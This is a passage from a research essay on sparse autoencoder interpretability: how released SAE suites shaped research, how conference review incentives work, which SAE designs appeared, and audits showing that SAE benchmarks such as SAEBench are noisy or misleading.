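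The method lowers total compute from A + LT to A + GT, where A is the compute for collecting activations, T the compute for training one SAE, L the number of layers and G the number of groups. It saved 42.5% on Pythia-160M, 53.3% on Pythia-410M and 53.7% on Pythia-1B. For Pythia-1B, that would reduce training from about 28 hours on one A100 to 13, at the speed assumed above.

Grouping caused a modest loss of quality. Ghilardi and colleagues found that it raised the fraction of variance unexplained by about 0.015. This fraction is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. When they replaced Pythia-1B's activations with reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose by about 6.4% with grouped SAEs and 5.8% with one SAE per layer. It rose by 8.1% with smaller SAEs on every layer that used the same total compute as the grouped ones. Automated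 descriptions of the latents were about as accurate with grouping as without it.

Grouping leaves A unchanged, so it saves less when running the model is a large part of the total cost. In the Gemma 2 2B example with all 26 layers, halving the number of SAEs would save about 35%. Ghilardi and colleagues tested the method only on Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, using eight GPUs donated by the cloud company Nscale, and left Gemma, Llama and Qwen to future work. Even this work on reducing the cost of SAEs was therefore limited to small models, although its longest run took only about a day.

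Reusing SAEs trained on one version of a model for another version also saves compute. When Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the chat version, the model's predictions were only slightly worse than with SAEs trained on the chat version. The base SAEs compared less favourably on reconstruction error. For the second suite, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the base SAEs on conversations instead of training new ones.

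Chopra's results suggest some caution about transfer. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the activations at layer 22 of Gemma 3 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original activations (1 means the same direction). The latent strengths computed by the SAE had a similarity of only 0.557. Chopra interprets this as a real change in the model that is hard to see in the raw activations. Part of the difference may come from the SAE, because each latent has a fixed threshold and a small shift in the activation can switch it on or off.

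### How far suppliers steered the research

If released suites influenced what people studied, SAE papers should cluster on the models those suites cover. Counting papers by model and suite would test this most directly. Lamsiyah and colleagues have recorded much of the necessary data in a public register, which has fields for the model and dictionary in each study they surveyed. They also label studies that mainly use or compare existing dictionaries, and report that these include many of the studies that edit a model's behaviour or build a system. They warn that their sample does not establish how common any practice is in the field.

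*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) illustrates why researchers use released suites. It tests whether automated descriptions of latents hold up across languages, scripts and rewordings. It uses Gemma Scope 2 because it aims to audit the tools that practitioners use, and Llama Scope to check the results on another model family. Choosing popular suites is sensible for an audit, and it also makes them more prominent. Gemma Scope 2 allowed the study to cover every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, and training sparse autoencoders for all those layers from scratch would have been very expensive.

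However, researchers were already concentrating on a few models before the large suites were released. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research had covered convolutional image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. These categories are broad and the statement is not specific to SAEs, but it suggests that researchers would have clustered on some set of familiar models even without the suites, partly because shared models make results easier to compare. The suites may have changed which models researchers chose more than how many they studied.

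The effect on the choice of layers is easier to see. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer, but most layers have only two residual-stream widths and two sparsity levels. Four layers in each model have a fuller set, with up to a million latents. In Gemma 3 1B these are layers 7, 13, 17 and 22. Chopra studied layers 7, 13 and 22, using three widths at medium sparsity, a combination the suite offers only at those four layers. Chopra concluded that safety training affects earlier layers more than other kinds of fine-tuning do. To test this at layer 3 with the same settings, a researcher would have to train new SAEs.

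Layer coverage can also make it hard to judge whether SAEs work. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent direction in an SAE's latents scored 42.3. The two methods did not have the same layers available, and the selected settings used layer 20 for the first and layer 25 for the second. The first method worked better as applied, but it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gap came from the SAE itself.

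Users of released SAEs also depend on the supplier's choice of training data. Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different kinds of text, and it did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspected the mostly English training data was responsible. Someone who used the suite to compare languages might therefore mistake a weakness in the SAEs for a property of Gemma.

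Before training its SAEs, the Qwen team removed activations of extreme size, most of them from the first token of an input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the team did not publish the exact cut-off, so users cannot apply the same filter. It also reports that six Llama Scope SAEs left 32% to 42% of the variance unexplained on Wikipedia text. The wider dictionaries left less unexplained at all three layers tested, but any study that uses these SAEs still misses a substantial part of what the model computes.

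The choice of architecture also determines how an SAE's latents activate. Both Gemma Scope suites use JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold for each latent, while Qwen-Scope keeps a set number of latents active on every token. To test whether a finding depends on the architecture, a group needs SAEs of both kinds on the same model. Google DeepMind says a new training technique in the second Gemma Scope suite fixed certain flaws in the first, so those flaws may have affected work based on the first suite.

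Google DeepMind supplied research questions along with the SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues ended their paper with Nanda's list of open problems, which included better SAE designs, tests of whether SAEs find a model's true concepts, and comparisons with fair baselines. In the 2025 list, McDougall and colleagues said they were less excited about fundamental research into new architectures and gave more attention to circuits and practical uses. University researchers worked on several of these problems, but many were obvious next steps that would probably have attracted attention anyway.

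A small grant application shows more directly how a lab's plans reduced funding for an independent suite of SAEs. Before Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, McGrath, a former DeepMind researcher, applied on the site Manifund for $10,000 to pay for computing (*Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*). He planned to find the best way to train SAEs, then release them for GPT-2 Small and for models of about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Nanda gave $4,000 and encouraged the project. He wrote that he had not funded the full amount mainly because Google DeepMind also hoped to release SAEs and he was wary of duplicated work. The project had raised $4,025 in total.

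## What conferences reward

University researchers with access to good SAEs still needed projects they could publish. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, of which the best-known general ones are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). If reviewers there prefer new methods and striking refutations, students have a reason to avoid slower work such as replication.

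### How reviewers judge a paper

Authors submit a finished paper by a fixed deadline, and several researchers review it without knowing who wrote it. For its 2026 conference, ICML set a deadline of 28 January, gave reviewers four weeks to write reviews, and planned to announce decisions on 30 April, after a discussion with the authors. Each reviewer scored the paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, then gave an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, oversees the discussion and weighs the reviews.

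ICLR and NeurIPS accept a minority of submissions. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and accepted 5,355, or 27.4%. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and ICLR accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 that reached a decision. According to ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet*, the conference had 11,603 submissions a year earlier and accepted 32% of them. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 24.52% of 21,575 main-track papers in 2025.

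At ICLR, acceptance depends largely on a paper's average rating. *Paper Copilot* (2025), a study of review data from AI conferences, found that most papers averaging below about 6.0 were rejected, and that submissions had grown most among papers averaging between 5.6 and 6.6. If one of a paper's four reviewers changes a rating by two points, the average moves by half a point, so one reviewer who strongly favors novelty could decide whether a borderline paper is accepted.

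In a post on submission policies for 2027, ICLR's organisers wrote that peer review helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. A doctoral student has only a few years to build a publication record, and each rejection adds months to a project. Publication rewards are also hard to separate from compute limits, because a group that publishes what reviewers like may get more GPUs, which then affect what it can study next.

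About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author who qualified as a reviewer. Those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Reviewers did not see the authors' names, so the gap probably reflects paper quality more than favouritism. Either way, it gives students new to SAEs another reason to work with an experienced mentor, who may also choose the research question.

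### What reviewers are told to value

The current reviewer instructions do not require a new method. NeurIPS tells reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method". ICML uses the same words and says that work offering new insight by evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". ICLR asks for "new, relevant, impactful knowledge" and says a paper need not achieve state-of-the-art results.

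Under these rules, a careful comparison of SAEs with linear probes should have as good a chance of acceptance as a new SAE design. A replication that confirms an earlier finding has a lower chance. ICML gives "a paper with well-known results" as an example of a strong reject, and describes a weak accept as having a contribution that others are likely to build on. A successful replication mostly makes researchers more confident in the earlier finding, so it gives them less to build on than a new SAE design does.

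Reviewers also have a lot of discretion in judging significance. ICLR's organisers say a paper's significance depends on whether its finding is "new, unexpected, and important", and call this judgement "entirely subjective". The two sample reviews in ICLR's guide both concern new reinforcement learning methods, and neither shows reviewers how to assess a replication. The favourable reviewer says the paper could be "a significant algorithmic contribution" and asks whether two of its theorems are really new. The unfavourable reviewer objects mainly to weak evidence, including missing experimental details and results that are not statistically significant.

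The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has different standards. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers decide whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. The journal deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel". A class report that merely reruns a published experiment would probably fail, but a systematic study of how well a published method holds up could pass. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, reviewers should accept papers that meet the criteria even if the contribution is modest. TMLR also has a certification for reproductions of published work.

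A researcher who wanted to replicate an SAE result therefore had somewhere to publish it. Publication rewards could explain a lack of replications only if students or their future employers valued a TMLR paper less than a conference paper. That is plausible, but the instructions alone don't show it. The two kinds of venue also overlap a little, since the 2026 Journal Track at NeurIPS includes 88 journal papers for presentation at the conference, 64 of them from TMLR. The main track accepted 5,290 papers in 2025.

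### How fast the field has grown

Counts of mechanistic interpretability papers all show rapid growth, but the totals depend on where and how people searched. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted accepted main-track papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL (language) and CVPR (vision). It used a program to extract keywords from titles and, where available, author-supplied keywords, then merge different names for the same topic. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) searched the Web of Science database for the exact phrase "mechanistic interpretability".

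For comparison, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) collected preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) in the general category for artificial intelligence.

| What was counted | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability papers at five conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | – | 13 | 27 | 100 |
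| All papers at those conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) | 3 | 9 | 23 | – |
| AI preprints (Maganur and Kejriwal) | 14,805 | 21,847 | 33,061 | 44,832 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of mechanistic interpretability papers at the five conferences rose almost eightfold, while the total number of papers rose by 63%, so the topic's share of papers grew from about 0.1% to 0.5%.

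Both counts of the field are probably too low, partly because a paper on SAEs may never use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also note that much of the field's work appeared on blogs and forums, which research databases leave out. Broader searches overcount because they include unrelated papers. In the medical database PubMed, most of the results concerned mechanistic explanations in medicine, such as models of brain tumours.

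The conference figures reflect both how many papers researchers submitted on the topic and how often reviewers accepted them. They show that reviewers were willing to accept papers on the topic, but not that reviewers favoured it. The growth may still have attracted students. Khanbayov and Kurban advise researchers to look for topics that are less than three years old, have recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year and have already reached several conferences. When they tested a similar rule on older data, 19 of the 71 topics it flagged in 2022 later tripled in size, twice the rate among all the topics they tracked.

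### Whether novelty helps a paper get in

The most direct figures come from ICLR 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored novelty separately. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) examined 100 papers with high scores for technical novelty and 100 with low scores. ICLR accepted 88 of the high-scoring papers and rejected 99 of the low-scoring ones.

This gap probably overstates the effect of novelty. The samples leave out the papers in the middle, where most of the difficult decisions are. The same reviewers scored novelty and recommended a decision, so someone who disliked a paper for another reason may have marked it down on both. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) also notes that the score's full name was "Technical Novelty and Significance", so a reviewer could reasonably have given a low score to a method they thought was new but useless.

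A measure of novelty that did not come from the reviewers would avoid some of these problems. *An Axiomatic Benchmark* also tested automated systems for scoring novelty. One of them, RAG-Novelty, would score an accepted paper higher than a rejected one about 83% of the time. Three other systems would do so between 45% and 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Even RAG-Novelty's result does not isolate the effect of novelty, because papers with newer ideas may also have better experiments or clearer writing.

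Researchers could separate these effects by giving similar reviewers two versions of the same paper, one presenting a method as new and the other as a variant of an older method, and comparing the ratings.

ICLR makes rejected papers and their reviews public, so a good observational study of SAE papers is already possible. Someone could sort the SAE submissions into new designs, applications, benchmarks, refutations and replications, and compare their acceptance rates. They could also count how often reviewers asked for more novelty and how often they asked for stronger baselines. Quoting a few reviews would illustrate these requests but wouldn't show how common they are.

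### Null results and refutations

A student who adds SAE latents to a spam filter and sees no improvement has a null result, because the method failed to help. Showing that SAEs, which many papers rely on, do worse than a linear probe on a wide range of tasks is a refutation, because it contradicts something many researchers believed. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (2017) makes a similar distinction between failed hypotheses that go unpublished and papers that expose flaws in models, datasets or scores.

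Null results are hard to publish, and leaving them out distorts the record. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) gives an example in which two teams report that a promising idea works, while eight other studies that found no benefit stay unpublished. It recommends reporting such failures within large comparison studies, because journals could not sensibly publish a separate paper on each one. A benchmark of many SAE designs could likewise include the ones that showed no benefit.

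The distortion can be large in other research areas. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. In 93% of the articles, researchers claimed to beat traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. The paper also cites a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues. They found that 96% of results were positive in standard papers, but only 44% were in Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the study finds. Some of the difference may arise because researchers use Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

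Publication bias may come more from authors than from reviewers. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) criticizes a "chronic allergy to negative results" in machine learning, but also cites evidence from other fields that authors' own choices contribute most to the bias. Those choices may reflect what authors expect editors to want. The paper proposes that reviewers judge the hypothesis and experimental design before they see any results.

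Refutations should do better under the usual criteria, because they are unexpected almost by definition. One of ICLR's two Outstanding Papers in 2026 showed that leading language models performed an average of 39% worse across six tasks when users gave instructions over several turns instead of all at once. The award suggests that reviewers can reward papers that expose weaknesses in widely used systems, though this one did not refute a research method.

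Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They describe a researcher who found that a new training method had been compared with a badly tuned baseline. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper about this and posted the finding only on Twitter. In another case, a published critique of a well-known paper received 2% as many citations as its target. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues want conferences to create a track for work that challenges influential papers, partly because finding and proving a deep flaw usually takes longer than the few weeks reviewers have.

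Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes because there is little systematic evidence. Several of their cases concern critiques of a single paper, which rarely look like ordinary research papers. The refutations of SAEs probably had a better chance of acceptance than these critiques, because reviewers can assess a study that compares SAEs with simple baselines on many datasets as they would any other research paper.

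Refutations also came fairly quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a 2021 study that cast doubt on claimed progress in deep reinforcement learning, including results up to six years old. Kantamneni and colleagues published their comparison of SAEs and probes only about 16 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. If the rewards for refuting SAEs were weak, that did not delay this paper for long. But researchers gain most from refuting a popular method, so a student who wanted to test an obscure SAE variant had much less to gain.

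Negative results have had a few outlets of their own. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions an online journal that had seen little recent activity, and a workshop series called I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB). Even ICBINB's *Reviewer Guidelines* for its 2026 workshop at ICLR list "Novelty and Significance" among the criteria, and one of its awards goes to the most surprising negative result.

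### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, NeurIPS (2026) announced that main-track authors would have to choose one of five contribution types, including Negative Results. Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret the criteria according to the type, and authors cannot change the type after submitting.

The new type is much closer to a refutation than to a null result. Under the reviewing guidelines, an experiment that simply failed is not enough. Authors must explain the failure through deeper analysis, though they do not have to offer a solution. The result must also contradict a popular belief and change how people approach an important question. One of the two example papers showed that standard explanations of why neural networks perform well on new data were inadequate. The other proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

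A paper testing SAEs against baselines might not belong in this category. NeurIPS places a negative study of AI in healthcare in its separate track for evaluations and datasets because it is mainly about evaluation. Researchers could submit an SAE comparison to the same track.

The new paper type gives some negative results an official place, but NeurIPS says the bar for significance and originality is high. It does little to help the student whose spam filter failed to improve, or someone who replicates an SAE refutation. By the time NeurIPS announced it, Google DeepMind had given SAEs lower priority and many researchers had heard that SAEs could lose to simple baselines. Another such result would be less surprising than the first, and strong evidence that SAEs beat those baselines might now attract more interest.

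The new type also came more than a year after the first prominent comparisons of SAEs with probes, so it cannot have encouraged them. Any reward the researchers expected would have had to come from the ordinary criteria or from attention outside the conferences.

ICLR responded to a different problem, the rising number of submissions. For 2027 it limited each author to 20 papers and allowed new authors only one submission without a co-author qualified to review. Its organisers said AI tools had made it much easier to produce something that looks like a paper, and linked to a post in which another conference's organisers called poor AI-generated interpretability research "slopterpretability". The 20-paper limit will affect few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The one-paper limit matters more to independent SAE researchers and students without an established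 co-author, who can no longer submit several small studies and see which one reviewers like.

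## New autoencoder designs and whether their gains were real

A new SAE design gives reviewers something original to judge, and researchers proposed many. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) lists ten changes to the original SAE, all dating from 2024. Most of the designers were trying to rebuild activations more accurately with the same number of active latents.

A better result on that trade-off can be misleading, either because it came from random variation between runs or because the improvement is real but has little to do with how useful the latents are.

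### The main designs of 2024

The penalty in the original SAE loss, weighted by α, is known as the L1 penalty. Besides switching latents off, it weakens those that stay on, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose one latent is active, its direction has length 1, and strength s would rebuild the activation best. If the SAE uses strength c instead, the loss is

(s − c)² + αc

plus a constant, which is smallest at c = s − α/2. With α = 0.4, a latent that should have strength 2 gets 1.8, and one that should have strength 0.5 gets 0.3.

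The Gated SAE was an early attempt to fix this. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, separated the choice of latents from the estimate of their strengths:

cᵢ = gᵢ × mᵢ

The gate gᵢ is 1 or 0 and determines whether latent i is active, while mᵢ sets its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gates, so it no longer reduces the strengths. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction error on language models of up to 7 billion parameters.

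JumpReLU, also from Google DeepMind, gives each latent its own learned threshold θᵢ. If uᵢ is the encoder's raw value for latent i, then

cᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

A value just above the threshold passes through at full strength. This jump makes training harder, because a small change in the threshold usually leaves the output unchanged and so gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. Training therefore relies on an approximate gradient, which adds another setting to tune.

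OpenAI's TopK drops the penalty and keeps the k largest values on each token. This removes the cause of shrinkage and lets the researcher set L0 directly, but a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK, by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, keeps the k × B largest values across a batch of B tokens. For example, if k = 2 and a batch has two tokens with values (2, 1, 0.1) and (3, 2.5, 1.5), TopK keeps two latents on each token, while BatchTopK keeps one on the first and three on the second. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold instead of comparing values across the batch.

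The Matryoshka SAE addresses a different flaw, absorption, in which a specialised latent takes over part of a general one. The latent for words beginning with "e" that stays silent on "elephant" is an example. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activation several times, using only the first m latents each time:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

With group sizes of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, for instance, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the input without the others. A general latent in that group must still activate on "elephant", even if a latent further down the list specialises in it, because the first reconstruction would otherwise miss that information.

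### Two university designs

Group Bias Adaptation comes from Yale, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, object to L1 because of shrinkage and to TopK because its latents depend heavily on the random starting values. Their method controls how often each latent fires. It divides the latents into groups with target frequencies that halve from one group to the next, such as 10%, 5% and 2.5% of tokens, so that some latents suit common features and others rare ones. Every 50 training steps it adjusts the bias b, a number added to the latent's raw value:

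- If the latent fires more often than its target, b falls by γr, where r is the latent's highest recent value and γ is a small constant.
- If the latent almost never fires, b rises by a similar amount based on the average for its group.

The team proved that a simplified version recovers every feature when the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions and certain other conditions hold. On language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the full method roughly matched TopK's trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and its latents were more similar across training runs.

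The paper describes the method as free of tuning, but its performance depends heavily on the target frequencies. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in synthetic tests with 128 known features, the method recovered all of them when the targets covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9% when they did not. TopK was also sensitive to the choice of k, with recovery falling from 98.4% at k = 20 to 23.4% at k = 50.

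Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, started from the complaint that SAE latents often track trivial patterns, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. The Harvard team reasoned that the topic of a passage changes slowly while grammar changes from word to word. They reserved 20% of the latents for slow-changing content and added a term to the loss:

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, z′ⱼ) ]

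Here zᵢ holds the strengths of the reserved latents on one token, z′ᵢ holds their strengths on the token before it, and s is cosine similarity. The term is small when a token resembles the one before it more than it resembles the other tokens in the batch. A second term is the same but with zᵢ and z′ᵢ swapped.

Temporal SAEs were better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from. They also steered Gemma 2 2B more coherently. Their reserved latents varied less from token to token, but this is weak evidence of quality because the loss rewards something close to it. They did no better on the usual scores, explaining 75% of the variance on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 75% for Matryoshka and 76% for BatchTopK.

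Other researchers soon disputed the assumption behind the design. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) points out that latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions instead of on neighbouring tokens, and trains SAEs on the average activation of a span of text. By September 2026, *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) was using Temporal SAEs as a baseline for another design, which works on chunks of text.

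### Who pursued better reconstruction

The table sets out where these designs came from and what each one improved.

| Design | Maker | Language models | Main reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Up to 7 billion parameters | Similar reconstruction with half the active latents |
| TopK, June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Reconstruction at a given sparsity |
| JumpReLU, July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 | Reconstruction at a given sparsity |
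| BatchTopK, December 2024 | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda | Gemma 2 2B | Reconstruction compared with TopK; mixed results against JumpReLU |
| Matryoshka, December 2024 | MATS fellows with Nanda | Gemma 2 2B | Less absorption and better separation of concepts; slightly worse reconstruction |
| Group Bias Adaptation, June 2025 | Yale and others | Up to 1.5 billion parameters | Agreement between training runs |
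| Temporal, November 2025 | Harvard | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | Detecting topics, steering |

In this table, companies led the pursuit of better reconstruction scores, which suggests that publication rewards at universities didn't cause it. The Google DeepMind team later regretted the metrics it had relied on in 2024. The two university designs were meant to improve other properties without making reconstruction worse. The table covers influential designs, so it can't show what the typical university paper was meant to improve.

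Conferences may still have had an influence, because company researchers publish at them too. But Karvonen and colleagues cite three of the ten changes, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka, as posts on the AI Alignment Forum, where posts don't need a reviewer's approval. Nanda is an author of four of the table's five designs from 2024. With so few people involved, one mentor's view of what mattered could account for much of the pattern.

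A simpler explanation, for both companies and universities, is that reconstruction was easy to measure. A researcher can calculate it for any SAE within minutes, without labelled data, and get nearly the same result every time.

The Harvard team used only one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, although Bhalla belongs to the Kempner Institute, which had hundreds of GPUs. The team said it chose the models, layers and settings to match SAEs already on Neuronpedia. By this account, the wish for comparable results explains the small models better than a shortage of hardware does.

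### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful latents. In their extreme example, an SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate one to every activation and reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, without explaining anything.

The benchmark has eight evaluations:

- **Loss recovered** compares the language model's predictions before and after the SAE's reconstruction replaces an activation.
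- **Automated interpretability** scores written descriptions of latents, much as Cunningham and colleagues did.
- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier on only the few latents most related to a concept.
- **Absorption** looks for gaps in latents that should detect a word's first letter.
- **RAVEL** tests whether an edit can change one fact and leave related facts alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.
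- **Unlearning** tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge without harming other abilities.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on data in which, for example, profession and gender always go together. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much better the classifier recognises profession.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a classifier for each of several professions, then switches off the latents that matter most to one of them. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others.

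The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order, three dictionary sizes and a wide range of L0. On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and then Matryoshka. But Matryoshka was best on five of the eight evaluations over most of the usual range of L0, by 30% to 40% on some of them. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction for every design but made most designs worse at keeping concepts separate.

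Better reconstruction therefore didn't reliably come with better results on the other tests. Reconstruction was still somewhat informative, since the original L1 design had the worst reconstruction and also did worse than all the others on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP.

Some of these differences also did not show up on small models. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, probably because a model that small represents concepts like professions only weakly. A group that tested only on Pythia could therefore have dismissed a good design. But Gemma 2 2B fits on a single consumer GPU, so few groups lacked the hardware to test on a larger model.

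ICML accepted the SAEBench benchmark in 2025, even though publication rewards supposedly discourage such slow, shared work. The benchmark came out of the MATS programme rather than a university group, with a grant from Open Philanthropy and computing from the cloud company Lambda. Only one of its 15 authors listed a university affiliation.

### Tests with known features

Unlike SAEBench, *SynthSAEBench* can compare latents with true features, because it generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. Like real concepts, the artificial features occur with very different frequencies. Some belong to hierarchies, as "golden retriever" belongs under "dog", and some tend to occur together. An SAE trains only on the activations, without access to the directions.

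The main score for a trained SAE pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. Another score measures whether each latent fires when its feature is present. Matryoshka did best on both despite poor reconstruction. Its lead held across different hierarchy depths and correlation strengths, so it doesn't seem to depend on one favorable synthetic setup.

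Matching Pursuit, a design by Costa and colleagues, chooses the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what is left. It had the best reconstruction of the five designs tested but learned the true features poorly. When the researchers squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its match to the true features got worse, a result that a paper reporting only reconstruction would have presented as progress. Reconstruction improved because the method was using accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild activations.

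A test on artificial data can't show which design is best on a language model, whose features may not be linear directions. But even though the test favours SAEs, the best design detected features less accurately than a simple supervised classifier.

### The audit of May 2026

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits five of SAEBench's evaluations, along with sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin, a researcher at University College London, Decode Research and MATS, is also an author of SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench*.

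Most of the evaluations involve random choices, such as which texts or latents to sample. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the five scores was measurement noise.

If a score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation s√2. When s is estimated from only five runs, a difference must exceed 2.78 × s√2, or about 3.93s, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The table applies this rule to two SAEs evaluated once each.

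| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, leaving other facts alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 |

At TPP's standard setting of 10 latents, the required difference is larger than the score itself. Three other SAEs, for Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama, showed broadly the same pattern.

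A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, where the true features are known. He then ranked the SAEs on artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, and compared each ranking with the ranking by true quality. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Sparse probing did reasonably well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs could be expected to learn. It was poor at distinguishing SAEs on the simplest tasks, where almost every SAE scored above 0.99 although their true quality varied widely. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting.

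SCR scores had a correlation of 0.65 with SAE quality when 10 latents were switched off and −0.64 when 500 were, so at the larger setting better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 latents, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so Chanin could not test them this way.

A separate check found that the steadier scores can miss a broken decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each latent fired as before but had another latent's direction, which would make the SAE useless for steering. Its scores on both kinds of sparse probing and on automated interpretability barely changed, because those evaluations depend only on when latents fire. Its scores on RAVEL, TPP and SCR all fell sharply. The two least reliable evaluations therefore detect wrong decoder directions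 that most of the others miss, and dropping them would leave fewer tests for this problem.

An SAE should generally improve as it trains. Chanin saved 28 checkpoints from each of four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, during training on 1.5 billion tokens. TPP scores fell during training for all four when 50 or more latents were switched off. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the metric's standard setting. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

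In the hardest test, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, each from three random starting points. The audit divided the variation in each score into parts due to the variant, the starting point, and fluctuation between checkpoints.

The evaluations produced 34 scores, counting each setting separately. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of them. Chance would produce a share that large less than once in a thousand tries. Four of the seven were basic measures, three of reconstruction and one of the share of latents that ever fire. The others were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's measure of leaving other facts unchanged. On nine of the 34 scores, each of the three starting points produced a different winner. Chanin notes that this result is weak evidence by itself, since three winners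 picked at random would all differ about 38% of the time.

The four variants may also have been almost equally good, in which case a score that failed to separate them would have been right. The variants differed on the reconstruction measures, but nobody knows whether that difference mattered for any use of the latents. Still, the result shows that researchers who compare similar SAEs only once on most of these scores have little reason to trust the winner.

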